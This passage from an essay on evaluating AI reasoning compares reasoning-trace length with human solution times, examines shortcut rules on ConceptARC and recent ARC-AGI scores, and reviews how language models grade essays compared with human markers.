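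Resnik's other example is hunting. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a dolphin scientist would learn a great deal from a shark whose brain was easy to examine, even if the mechanisms differed. That is a good reason to study language models, but it doesn't help an evaluator infer a mechanism from a score. The scientist learns by examining the shark, whereas a score is like a count of the fish it catches.

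### Do models think for longer where people do?

Solution times, a process measure, have produced some of the most striking evidence of convergence. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared how long people spent on problems with the length of models' reasoning traces, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the study covered seven kinds of problem, and arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, while ARC's coloured-grid puzzles were the most demanding.

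*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with the time people took on the same problems. Nobody had trained the model to match human times. Within each kind of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, so trace length accounted for about a third of the variation in human time. Across the seven kinds, the correlation was 0.97, though that figure rests on only seven averages.

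A correlation like this can arise without a shared algorithm. Anna and Chloe would both need longer for 1,347 × 2,816 than for 13 × 14, because larger numbers take more work with either method. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues have since defended the match as being at the "rational rather than algorithmic level", meaning that both systems spend more effort on problems that require more.

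Vankov and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning traces written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and in one condition removed them. Accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote roughly as much for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, although people took longer on the two-digit ones. The researchers suspect that models have simply learned from their training data to write more about problems that look difficult.

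Hu and Wang found that the model's effort setting barely changes how much it writes about arithmetic, so changing that setting is a weak test. This finding doesn't explain why removing the trace did so little harm. But they also have evidence against simple imitation. In earlier work, Hu and colleagues studied smaller models trained to copy the traces of reasoning models. If imitating long demonstrations were enough, the smaller models should have matched human times about as well as the originals did. They still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the originals.

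Question length could also explain the match, since longer questions take longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between question length and human time in problems about finding the best explanation. After the researchers controlled for length, the link between human time and gpt-oss-120b's trace length remained highly significant. The same problems therefore seem to take more work for both humans and the model.

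Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed 4,091 human attempts at 400 grid puzzles alongside the traces of several reasoning models. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer traces, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failures, whereas the models' traces were longer when they failed. People seem to give up early on some puzzles they can't solve, while models keep writing.

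The comparison is limited because each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare different models' attempts at the same puzzle. Results on intuitive reasoning went in the same direction, but on a relational reasoning task, where each model made only five to eight errors, the direction for models depended on the analysis. Still, the grid puzzles show that two systems can find the same problems hard but behave quite differently when they fail.

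### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers know the school algorithm for addition exactly, so they can compare a model's internal steps with it. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning, and traced how some features activate others. Their map comes from a simplified stand-in for the model, so they tested such maps by intervening on the model itself.

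A pupil who adds 36 and 59 by the school method works from right to left:

1. Add the units: 6 + 9 = 15.
2. Write down the 5 and carry the 1.
3. Add the tens and the carried 1: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.
4. Read off the answer, 95.

When the model adds 36 and 59 without a reasoning trace, it follows two paths in parallel. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

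When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They suggest that it learned to explain addition separately from learning to add.

The school method and the model's method both use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and people can also estimate a sum. But the school method needs the carry to get the tens digit, whereas the model has no carrying step and gets the tens from its estimate. At the level of digits and sizes, the two methods use similar representations but different algorithms.

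A defender of contravariance can fairly reply that adding two-digit numbers is easy, so the principle allows several solutions. It might still hold for longer sums. But the model that adds this way is a general model trained on an enormous range of text, and that breadth didn't force it to add as schoolchildren do. A model that writes out its reasoning may also write out the school steps. Hu and Wang found that gpt-oss-120b wrote more when a sum in digits required a carry, much as people took longer over such sums. This is evidence about the written work, and the model could still produce each line through parallel internal paths.

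The difference in algorithm would also affect mistakes, though not always visibly. If the model's estimate slipped from 92 to 88, it would choose the nearest number ending in 5, which is 85. A pupil who forgot to carry the 1 would give the same answer, so a teacher couldn't tell the two apart from that answer alone. She could tell them apart by setting 32 + 57, which needs no carrying. The pupil would correctly answer 89, but a model that estimated the sum at 95 would choose the nearest number ending in 9 and answer 99.

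## Reasoning benchmarks and generalization to new cases

Two methods of addition can give the same answer to 36 + 59 but different answers to 32 + 57. A teacher can choose the second sum to tell them apart only if she knows which methods she is comparing. Designers of reasoning benchmarks usually don't know how a model might approach a task, so they set puzzles nobody has seen before, hoping that only a solver who understands the idea behind a puzzle will get it right.

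The best-known benchmark of this kind is ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. As in ConceptARC, each puzzle has a few demonstrations (grids before and after a change) and a test grid to transform by the same rule. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. Language models usually get the grids as tables of digits, where each digit is only a label for a colour (0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on).

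In a simple puzzle of this kind, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is a single cell. Rule A takes the colour in the middle. Rule B finds the digits that occur least often and returns the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one.

| | Row of cells | As digits | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | red, grey, cyan | 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Demonstration | blue, blue, yellow, blue, blue | 1 1 4 1 1 | 4 | 4 |
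| Test | green, magenta, brown | 3 6 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Altered test | orange, red, brown | 7 2 9 | 2 | 7 |

Both rules fit the demonstrations and pass the test. They give different answers only on the altered test, where the middle digit is no longer the second smallest.

The rows in the table are invented, but rule B comes from a real test. Beger and colleagues gave models a ConceptARC puzzle whose intended rule was to pick out the middle colour. A human participant and OpenAI's o3 stated that rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stated rule B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated something very similar. Claude and Gemini still produced the correct grid, so an evaluator who marked only the grids would have given them full credit.

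### Grading the rule as well as the grid

ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, such as "above and below" and "inside and outside", with 30 test grids for each. Beger and colleagues asked o3, Claude and Gemini for an output grid and a rule in words for each of the 480 test grids. They took the human grids and rules from an earlier study's unpublished data.

The team then sorted the rules by hand. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the designers' concept, "correct-unintended" if it worked on the demonstrations by other means, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit the demonstrations. One person graded each rule, another reviewed the grade, and the group discussed doubtful cases. When four people independently graded a sample of 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed on about 85% of the rules on average.

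With text input, medium reasoning effort and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly above the human 73%. But it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, while people did so for about 7% of theirs.

Some of the unintended rules relied on the digits. In one puzzle about above and below, o3 recoloured cells according to which colour had the larger number, and this happened to work in both demonstrations. Other rules were long procedures with no visible connection to the concept, or separate instructions for each demonstration.

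The published percentages also let us calculate how often the intended rule was stated across all 480 puzzles, including those where the grid was wrong. With text, for example, o3 got 75.6% of the puzzles right. It stated the intended rule for 72.7% of those and 9.4% of the rest, or about 57% overall (0.756 × 72.7% + 0.244 × 9.4%). All the figures below are for medium effort with Python.

| Model | Input | Correct grids | Intended rules |
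|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | text | 75.6% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | text | 55.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | text | 60.4% | 46% |
| o3 | images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | images | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | images | 5.8% | 23.5% |

With text inputs, o3 beat Claude by about 20 points on grid accuracy but had no lead in stating the intended rules. Someone comparing only accuracy would confidently conclude that o3 had grasped the concepts better, which the rules don't support.

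With images, accuracy instead understates how often the models understood a puzzle. All three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Many of the failures came from visual errors, such as misjudging the size of a grid or putting an object a cell or two out of place. The researchers found such errors in about half of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Python raised o3's accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it let o3 analyse the image with software.

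Even the answer format can hide a model's ability. When the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format, Claude's accuracy with text and no Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, almost exactly the human figure.

An average can also hide opposite strengths. Given text input and access to Python, o3 scored 80% on puzzles about counting, while people scored 61%. On puzzles that required tidying up a messy pattern, o3 scored 46.7% and people scored 89%. The models seem to struggle to reproduce a large grid with small corrections, whereas answers to the counting puzzles are often a single row or column.

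### How far to trust the rules

People saw images, while the models that did well were given digits. People who worked from tables of digits might also look for patterns in the numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. When o3 was given images instead, about 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. This is only a partial check, because o3 could use Python to turn the image back into numbers, and misreading an image can also lead to a rule that looks like a shortcut.

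The human figure of 7% is uncertain too. For about 19% of people's correct grids, the team couldn't classify the rule because it was missing or unclear. If all of those rules were shortcuts, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. This is unlikely, but the true figure could easily be above 7%. Leaving out the unclassifiable rules gives about 9%. The earlier study also collected no rules from people who got the grid wrong, so the last column of the table has no human figure.

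It is also hard to be sure that a model used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the accompanying grid in more than 90% of cases for every model, but a rule can match a grid without having been used to produce it. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 matches its answer of 95, although the model reached 95 in another way.

The grades describe a model's general tendencies better than its approach to any one puzzle. When the researchers ran 48 test grids three times, overall accuracy and the mix of rules stayed about the same. But a model's rule for a given grid received the same grade all three times only about 55% of the time. Claude might therefore state the middle-colour rule on another attempt.

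A rule can also count as unintended and still generalize. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether an area of background connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a substitute for the real concept, although it is a sound way to find out whether something lies inside a closed outline and would work on shapes the model had never seen. Chloe's halving and doubling would also count as unintended in a test of whether pupils multiply by splitting numbers into tens and units, yet it never fails. The grade measures how close a rule is to the concept the designers had in mind, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the rule generalizes has to try it on new cases.

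### ARC and its successors in late 2026

The ConceptARC study tested models from 2025, and scores on the ARC series have risen sharply since. In 2025, the best entry in the annual competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, according to ARC Prize, which runs the competition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the winning entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25%, and four teams passed the target of 85%.

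*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people solved 100% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, counting a task as solved if at least two of the two to ten people who tried it succeeded. A task that eight out of ten people failed would still count. The figure shows that the tasks are possible for people without special training, but it overstates how well a typical person would do.

Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, and then reach the goal. People could solve all the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026.

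By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it selects, while in the other it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the other, Faisal reports, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

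OpenAI had already complained that the standard setup understated what its models could do, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard setup has the advantage of treating models from different companies alike. But a person playing the games remembers the reasoning behind each move when making the next, so the setup that preserves the model's reasoning seems fairer for a comparison with people.

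ARC-AGI-3 also counts actions, which is a process measure. In the setup that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. The result is strong evidence that Astra did not find solutions by trying everything. It is weaker evidence that Astra plays as people do, because its action counts were so different from those of the median successful person. Astra's notes included plans in a code-like shorthand, with the coordinates of each control and the order in which to use them.

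These scores make it very likely that current models can solve new puzzles by some general method. They don't show whether humans use the same method, for the same reason that the earlier calculation with new exam questions didn't. ARC Prize itself says that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most situations outside the games.

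### What a held-out score guarantees

A held-out set consists of test items that developers can't use for training. *ARC Prize 2025* reports leading scores only on sets that the organisers keep private or nearly private, which reduces the risk that a model was trained on the answers or fits the published puzzles too closely.

If the private puzzles are a random sample from a source, the score is a fair estimate of the system's accuracy on other puzzles from that source. With *n* puzzles and a true accuracy of *p*, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an accuracy of 85% on 100 puzzles, this is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 3.6 percentage points, so a score from 78% to 92% would be unsurprising.

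The guarantee covers only that source. Suppose the person who designs the middle-colour puzzles usually arranges colours in the order of their digits. Rule B will then keep working on most of this designer's new puzzles, however carefully the organisers guard them. If rules A and B agree on 98% of the designer's puzzles, a model that follows rule B perfectly will score about 98%, and a set of 100 puzzles can hardly distinguish it from a model that follows rule A. The same model might do very badly on puzzles from someone who arranges colours at random.

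Claude used a shortcut like this in a ConceptARC puzzle where the task was to identify the shape at the bottom of a pile. It chose the colour with the lowest density, which it calculated by dividing the number of visible cells by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. A shape under others usually has cells missing, so its density tends to be low. The rule worked on the demonstrations, and Beger and colleagues note that it would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. But it would wrongly pick the top shape if an L of five cells lay on a solid 4 × 4 square. The square would have 11 of its 16 cells showing, a density of 0.69, while the L would fill five cells of a 3 × 3 box, a density of 0.56.

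Machine-learning researchers call the general problem underspecification. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described it in 2020 in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The model a developer gets may depend on chance, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting connection strengths.

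D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of network repeatedly, changing only those random choices. The resulting models scored almost the same on ordinary held-out data. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use cases that differ from the training data in some chosen way. Networks that recognised objects almost equally well in normal photographs differed more on distorted ones. In a separate test, networks that were almost equally good at detecting eye disease differed more when the pictures came from a type of camera missing from the training data. A hospital with that camera could not have used the ordinary test score to choose among them.

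Those networks shared a design and a training procedure, but systems with nearly equal scores can differ far more. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which has no neural network and searches for short programs that explain a puzzle's demonstrations. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, which they describe as on a par with the top three private scores of 2025. The public and private sets contain different puzzles, so the comparison is rough. Still, no one could tell from the scores alone that AlexNot searched through readable programs while last year's winner was purely neural.

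### Changing the questions

Evaluators can look for shortcuts by altering test items in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who understands them, such as rewording a question, replacing the names and symbols, or changing a detail so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. If a change lowers a model's scores but not people's, that suggests the model relied on whatever changed. Researchers found this pattern in letter-string puzzles, in which the solver works out, for example, what *ijk* becomes if *abc* becomes *abd*. Beger and colleagues recount that GPT-3 reached human-level accuracy on these puzzles, but that in later studies GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on variations that gave people no trouble.

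More recently, Beger and colleagues changed only the digits in ARC, replacing each with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on. They tested GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, twice on each version. On the first ARC, its accuracy in the two runs was 77.2% and 80.8% with digits, but only 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from 22.5% and 23.5% with digits to 16.8% and 13.5% with symbols.

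The researchers suggest that the model had adapted too closely to the digits because its training included ARC puzzles. That would explain the results, but a simpler explanation is that a table full of punctuation marks may be harder for a model to read, since the marks have other uses in text. Keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one represents would help to distinguish these explanations, because it would break any association with the usual colours without introducing strange symbols. Either way, the model kept more than four-fifths of its accuracy on the first ARC, so dependence on the usual digits can explain only a minor part of its success there. On ARC-AGI-2 it lost about a third of its accuracy.

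Not every alteration lowers the score. One edition of *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday encounters between robots and people, gives the model the norms of a particular setting and requires it to follow them. Because a model might pass by ignoring these norms and doing what is usually polite, *LUDIUS* also tested models with the norms reversed. In 56 of 57 cases where a model had passed with the original norms, it also passed with the reversed ones. A model acting on habit would have passed one version and failed the other, so this is good evidence that the models were following the norms they were given. The task is easier than ARC in one respect, because the model is told the rule and doesn't have to infer it.

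Altering a puzzle can reveal only the shortcuts that someone thinks to test for. Renaming the colours in the pile puzzle, for example, would never expose Claude's density rule, because it doesn't change the shapes. Some researchers therefore search for failures deliberately, as they did with Go programs that could beat the best human players. For people, a keystone set would make much of this searching unnecessary, but nobody knows how to construct one for a model.

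### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably a model answers easy questions, whereas benchmarks usually reward a model for the hardest questions it can answer. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change things like the wording, the objects or the layout.

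The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they were able to solve the tasks but didn't do so every time.

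A drop of this kind follows partly from arithmetic. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.97 and makes its mistakes at random. It will get four answers in a row right with probability 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.89. With four attempts at each of four questions, it will get all sixteen answers right with probability 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 0.61. The leading models did much better than this, so their mistakes must cluster in certain families of questions. Someone deciding where to use a model can therefore find its weak areas and avoid them.

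Visual perception is the largest weak area, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark. Extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. A model that misreads a picture can reason about it for longer and still get the wrong answer. Beger and colleagues had seen something similar with o3 on the ConceptARC images, where raising its reasoning effort from low to medium without Python left its accuracy at around 6%.

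The failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also chose tasks that most people can do, which is a lower standard than doing them perfectly sixteen times in a row. People also make mistakes on simple tasks like counting mugs, especially when they are bored. To say whether 85.8% is below human level, an evaluator would need to know how many people get every question in a family right on every attempt.

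## Essay grading

Essays have no answer key, unlike ARC puzzles, which each have one correct grid. Researchers therefore usually judge an automatic grader by how closely its marks match human ones, but a grader can match them well while responding to quite different features of the essays than human graders do.

Ellis Page coined two words for this problem in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967). A "trin" is a quality a human judge cares about for its own sake, such as an apt choice of words. A "prox" is something a computer can measure that tends to accompany a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Page first set out to simulate human marks "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced". In Pylyshyn's terms, he was aiming at most for weak equivalence.

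### Which one is the computer?

At least four teachers independently judged the overall quality of 272 essays by high school students. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 proxes in each one. The teachers tended to give higher marks to essays with longer words (a correlation of 0.51), more commas (0.34) and more words overall (0.32). They tended to give lower marks to essays with many common words (−0.48) or spelling mistakes (−0.21). Page then used regression to find the weighting of the 30 proxes that best predicted the teachers' marks. The predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the marks.

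Page tested the method by working out the weights on 138 essays and using them to grade 138 others, which four people also graded. He published the correlations between the five sets of grades under the heading "Which One is the Computer?"

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.51 | | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.53 | | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.48 | | 0.59 |
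| E | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.59 | |

The answer isn't in the paper and can't be worked out from the table. But Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order, which matters a great deal to a human reader. The program did well because students normally put their words in a sensible order. Shuffling the words within every sentence would leave most of the 30 proxes unchanged, although no teacher could follow the result.

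Critics had expected a computer to fail at judging creativity. To test this, Page asked 32 English teachers to rate five qualities in another 256 essays. The same proxes predicted the ratings for creativity (0.71) about as well as those for ideas (0.72) and mechanics (0.69). None of the proxes measures originality, so the essays that teachers rated as creative presumably also had features the program could count, such as longer words.

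### Equal agreement, different criteria

Most researchers now measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the two graders' marks for the same essay. Squaring makes a two-point difference count four times as much as a one-point difference. The disagreement expected by chance is the same average taken over every possible pairing of one grader's marks with the other's, regardless of which essays they belong to. QWK is 1 if the graders always agree and 0 if they agree no better than chance.

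Suppose a teacher gives each of six essays a mark out of five by averaging its scores for quality of argument and range of vocabulary. Program A marks only the argument, and program B marks only the vocabulary.

| Essay | Teacher | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each program differs from the teacher by one point on four of the six essays, so its observed disagreement is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The disagreement expected by chance is 4.67 for both programs, so each has a QWK with the teacher of 1 − 0.67 ÷ 4.67, or 0.86. This is well above 0.70, the level that testing specialists prefer according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). But the programs' QWK with each other is only 0.50. If a seventh student makes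 an excellent argument in very plain words, the teacher will give 3, program A will give 5 and program B will give 1.

Some studies instead report correlations, which don't measure how harsh a grader is. A program that gave every essay one mark less than the teacher did would still correlate perfectly with the teacher. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam. Their correlations with the human marks were similar, from 0.47 to 0.56. Yet on a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest averaged 189 points below.

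Such differences can determine who passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human marks but failed when marked by Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harsher models. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-marked essays to estimate how harsh the model was and corrected its other marks. This removed the general harshness but left the disagreements about particular essays. The share of wrongly failed essays fell to 10%, but the model now also passed 16% that the human marks would have failed.

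### How closely models and people agree

Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of language models as essay graders, published between January 2022 and August 2025. The QWK values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many were below 0.70. The reviewers didn't calculate an average, because some studies reported only their best result and others reported a range. In one study, the values ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the prompt and the essays.

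Two newer studies also give quite different results. Mathew, Taher and colleagues tested six GPT and Llama models, including GPT-5 mini, in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (2026). On two sets of American school essays, the human raters had a QWK of 0.72 with each other, but no model exceeded 0.30 with either rater. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska obtained about 0.60 from a Llama model on another collection of American school essays in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026). On essays by English learners, where the model had to mark six qualities separately, its best result was 0.32.

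Results also vary between universities. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments. The best QWK was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model was best everywhere. Averaging the three models' marks didn't reliably help, because the models tended to make the same errors.

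Agreement between human markers is a modest standard for a model to meet. In earlier studies of university marking cited by Corsi and colleagues, correlations between two markers mostly ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. In the new study, the best model's rank correlation with the human marks on Cambridge assignments was 0.67, well within that range. The comparison is rough because each Cambridge assignment had a single final mark, and the figures for pairs of markers come from other essays. Still, an evaluator could reasonably call that model human-level at ranking these assignments without knowing which qualities in an assignment lead it to give higher marks.

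### What the models reward

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including its length, the variety of its vocabulary and the complexity of its sentences. The models' marks followed such features more closely than the human marks did. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes this as rewarding "style over substance".

That may be right, but the comparison has a statistical weakness. Random error in a person's marks weakens their correlation with every feature of the essays. A model that marks more consistently could therefore show stronger correlations with vocabulary even if it gave vocabulary no more weight than the person did. Corsi and colleagues make a similar point about averaging several models' marks, which reduces random error and so strengthens the correlations.

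Mathew and colleagues found that models were more generous than people to short, undeveloped school essays that addressed the question, and stricter about small language mistakes in long, well-developed ones. Language-checking software found at least one error in every essay that human raters had given full marks, so the raters evidently tolerated some mistakes. Kucia and colleagues also found models harsher than people on grammar and conventions. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models gave essays with informal language or non-native phrasing lower scores than people did.

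These studies seem to disagree about length, since the models rewarded it more than people did in the university assignments but less in the school essays. The human markers may explain part of the difference. In the school essays, human scores rose substantially with length, probably because a longer essay had more room to develop its argument. A model that gave length only moderate weight could then appear to score short school essays and long university assignments too high.

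Models can also be more lenient than people overall. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study of 50 bioscience essays in which ChatGPT gave higher average marks than human markers did.

Mathew and colleagues and Corsi and colleagues both found that models marked the weakest essays too high and the strongest too low. Some of this would happen with any second marker, because the essays with the highest marks include some that the first marker happened to overrate, and another marker will tend to give those lower marks. Sunkavalli controlled for this with four sets of American essays that two people had marked independently. He sorted the essays by the first person's marks but compared the models' marks with the second person's. The models still squeezed the marks towards the middle on two sets, but not on the third, and they spread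 them out on the fourth. Excellent students therefore have some reason to worry that a model will undervalue their work, but it depends on the type of essay.

### Comparing the reasons

A grader's explanation might show whether it reached its mark the way a person would. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) examines 30 emails that American college students wrote in Chinese. One of the two human raters gave written reasons, and seven models gave marks and reasons after seeing a few marked examples. GPT-4o's agreement with the two raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.86 and 0.90, and the raters' agreement with each other was 0.87.

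The researchers converted each explanation into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning and measured how similar the models' explanations were to the rater's. Their figures mostly show less similarity when the marks matched, although they conclude the opposite. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average similarity was 0.57 when its mark matched the rater's and 0.62 when the marks differed by one point. The average was also higher for one-point differences in four of the five other models that had more than one such essay. With only 10 to 19 essays in each group, these differences may well be chance, but the figures give no sign that a model that gives the same mark as the rater does so for the same reasons.

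Mathew and colleagues found that the models' marks were consistent with their feedback, with higher marks accompanying more praise. They also trained a separate program to predict each model's marks from the praise and criticism in that model's feedback. The best predictor was praise for ideas for GPT-4.1 and criticism of conventions such as spelling for GPT-3.5. Such feedback can help a student, but as with the rules that models gave for ConceptARC puzzles, a good fit doesn't show that the reasons in the feedback produced the mark.

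### Criteria that a model represents but may not use

Researchers with access to a model's internals can test whether it judges different qualities separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) did this in *Inside the Scorer* with 25 open-weight base models, which anyone can download and which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The models graded 75 responses to an English test for college students in Taiwan. The researchers used probes to predict the human scores from the models' internal activity. For full essays, the probes explained an average of 77% of the variation in scores at each model's most informative layer.

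The team then looked for the individual criteria in the scoring guide, known as a rubric:

1. They had another model damage good responses in one respect at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters confirmed that they could tell which quality had suffered.
2. They compared each model's activity on the originals and the damaged versions. The average difference gave a "direction" for each criterion, meaning a pattern of activity that they could add to the model.
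3. While the model graded a damaged response, they added one of these directions and recorded how the score changed.

For the longer tasks, the directions were partly distinct, so the models represented some of the differences between the criteria. If a model also used the directions separately, adding the grammar direction should help a response with damaged grammar much more than adding the vocabulary direction. But across all the tests, the matching direction helped only about 2% more than a mismatched one. Adding almost any of the directions raised the score, and the one for spelling and punctuation had the strongest general effect.

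The direction for the argument's relevance was one of the most distinct, but adding it had no detectable effect on the score. Researchers may be able to read information from a model's activity that the model doesn't use in its answer. Or they may have found a poor direction for relevance, which is harder to isolate than spelling. Information about the human scores also usually faded in the models' later layers, close to where they produce the answer, which is another sign that the models may not use all the information researchers can read.

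The experiment was small, with each direction drawn from only 5 to 12 pairs of responses, so noise may have hidden some of the separation between criteria. With the most reliably measured directions, the matching direction had an advantage of about 8%. The largest model had about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models' own scores had a median correlation of only 0.41 with the human scores, but the seven models that agreed best with people showed the same lack of separate control. None of the 25 models had the further training that commercial chatbots receive, so the result may not apply to GPT-5.4 or Claude.

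People don't judge the criteria entirely separately either. A teacher who likes an essay may also give it a generous mark for grammar, which researchers call a halo effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' shared control may mirror this habit, but they couldn't check because they had only overall human scores. Sunkavalli compared models with trained raters on two sets of essays and found that no model had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because an earlier comparison across different exams had suggested the opposite. Asking a model to mark each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect.

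### Padding an answer

Older automatic graders were easy to fool with length. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, cite a test in which repeating the whole response raised the score by an average of 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6. They tried the same trick on a newer system, in which GPT-5 models look for specific features in an answer and a regression formula turns these into a score from 1 to 5. The system grades students' answers about how they would handle situations such as a quarrel between two leaders of a group project.

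| Change to the response | Average score | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Repeating the whole response | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Restating the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Adding a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |

The effect size *d* expresses the change in standard deviations, so all of these effects are small. Restating the scenario made responses 77% longer without affecting the average score. Scores hardly fell until random spelling errors affected about a third of the characters. When Walsh and Ivan paired responses with questions about a different skill, the average score dropped to 1.69.

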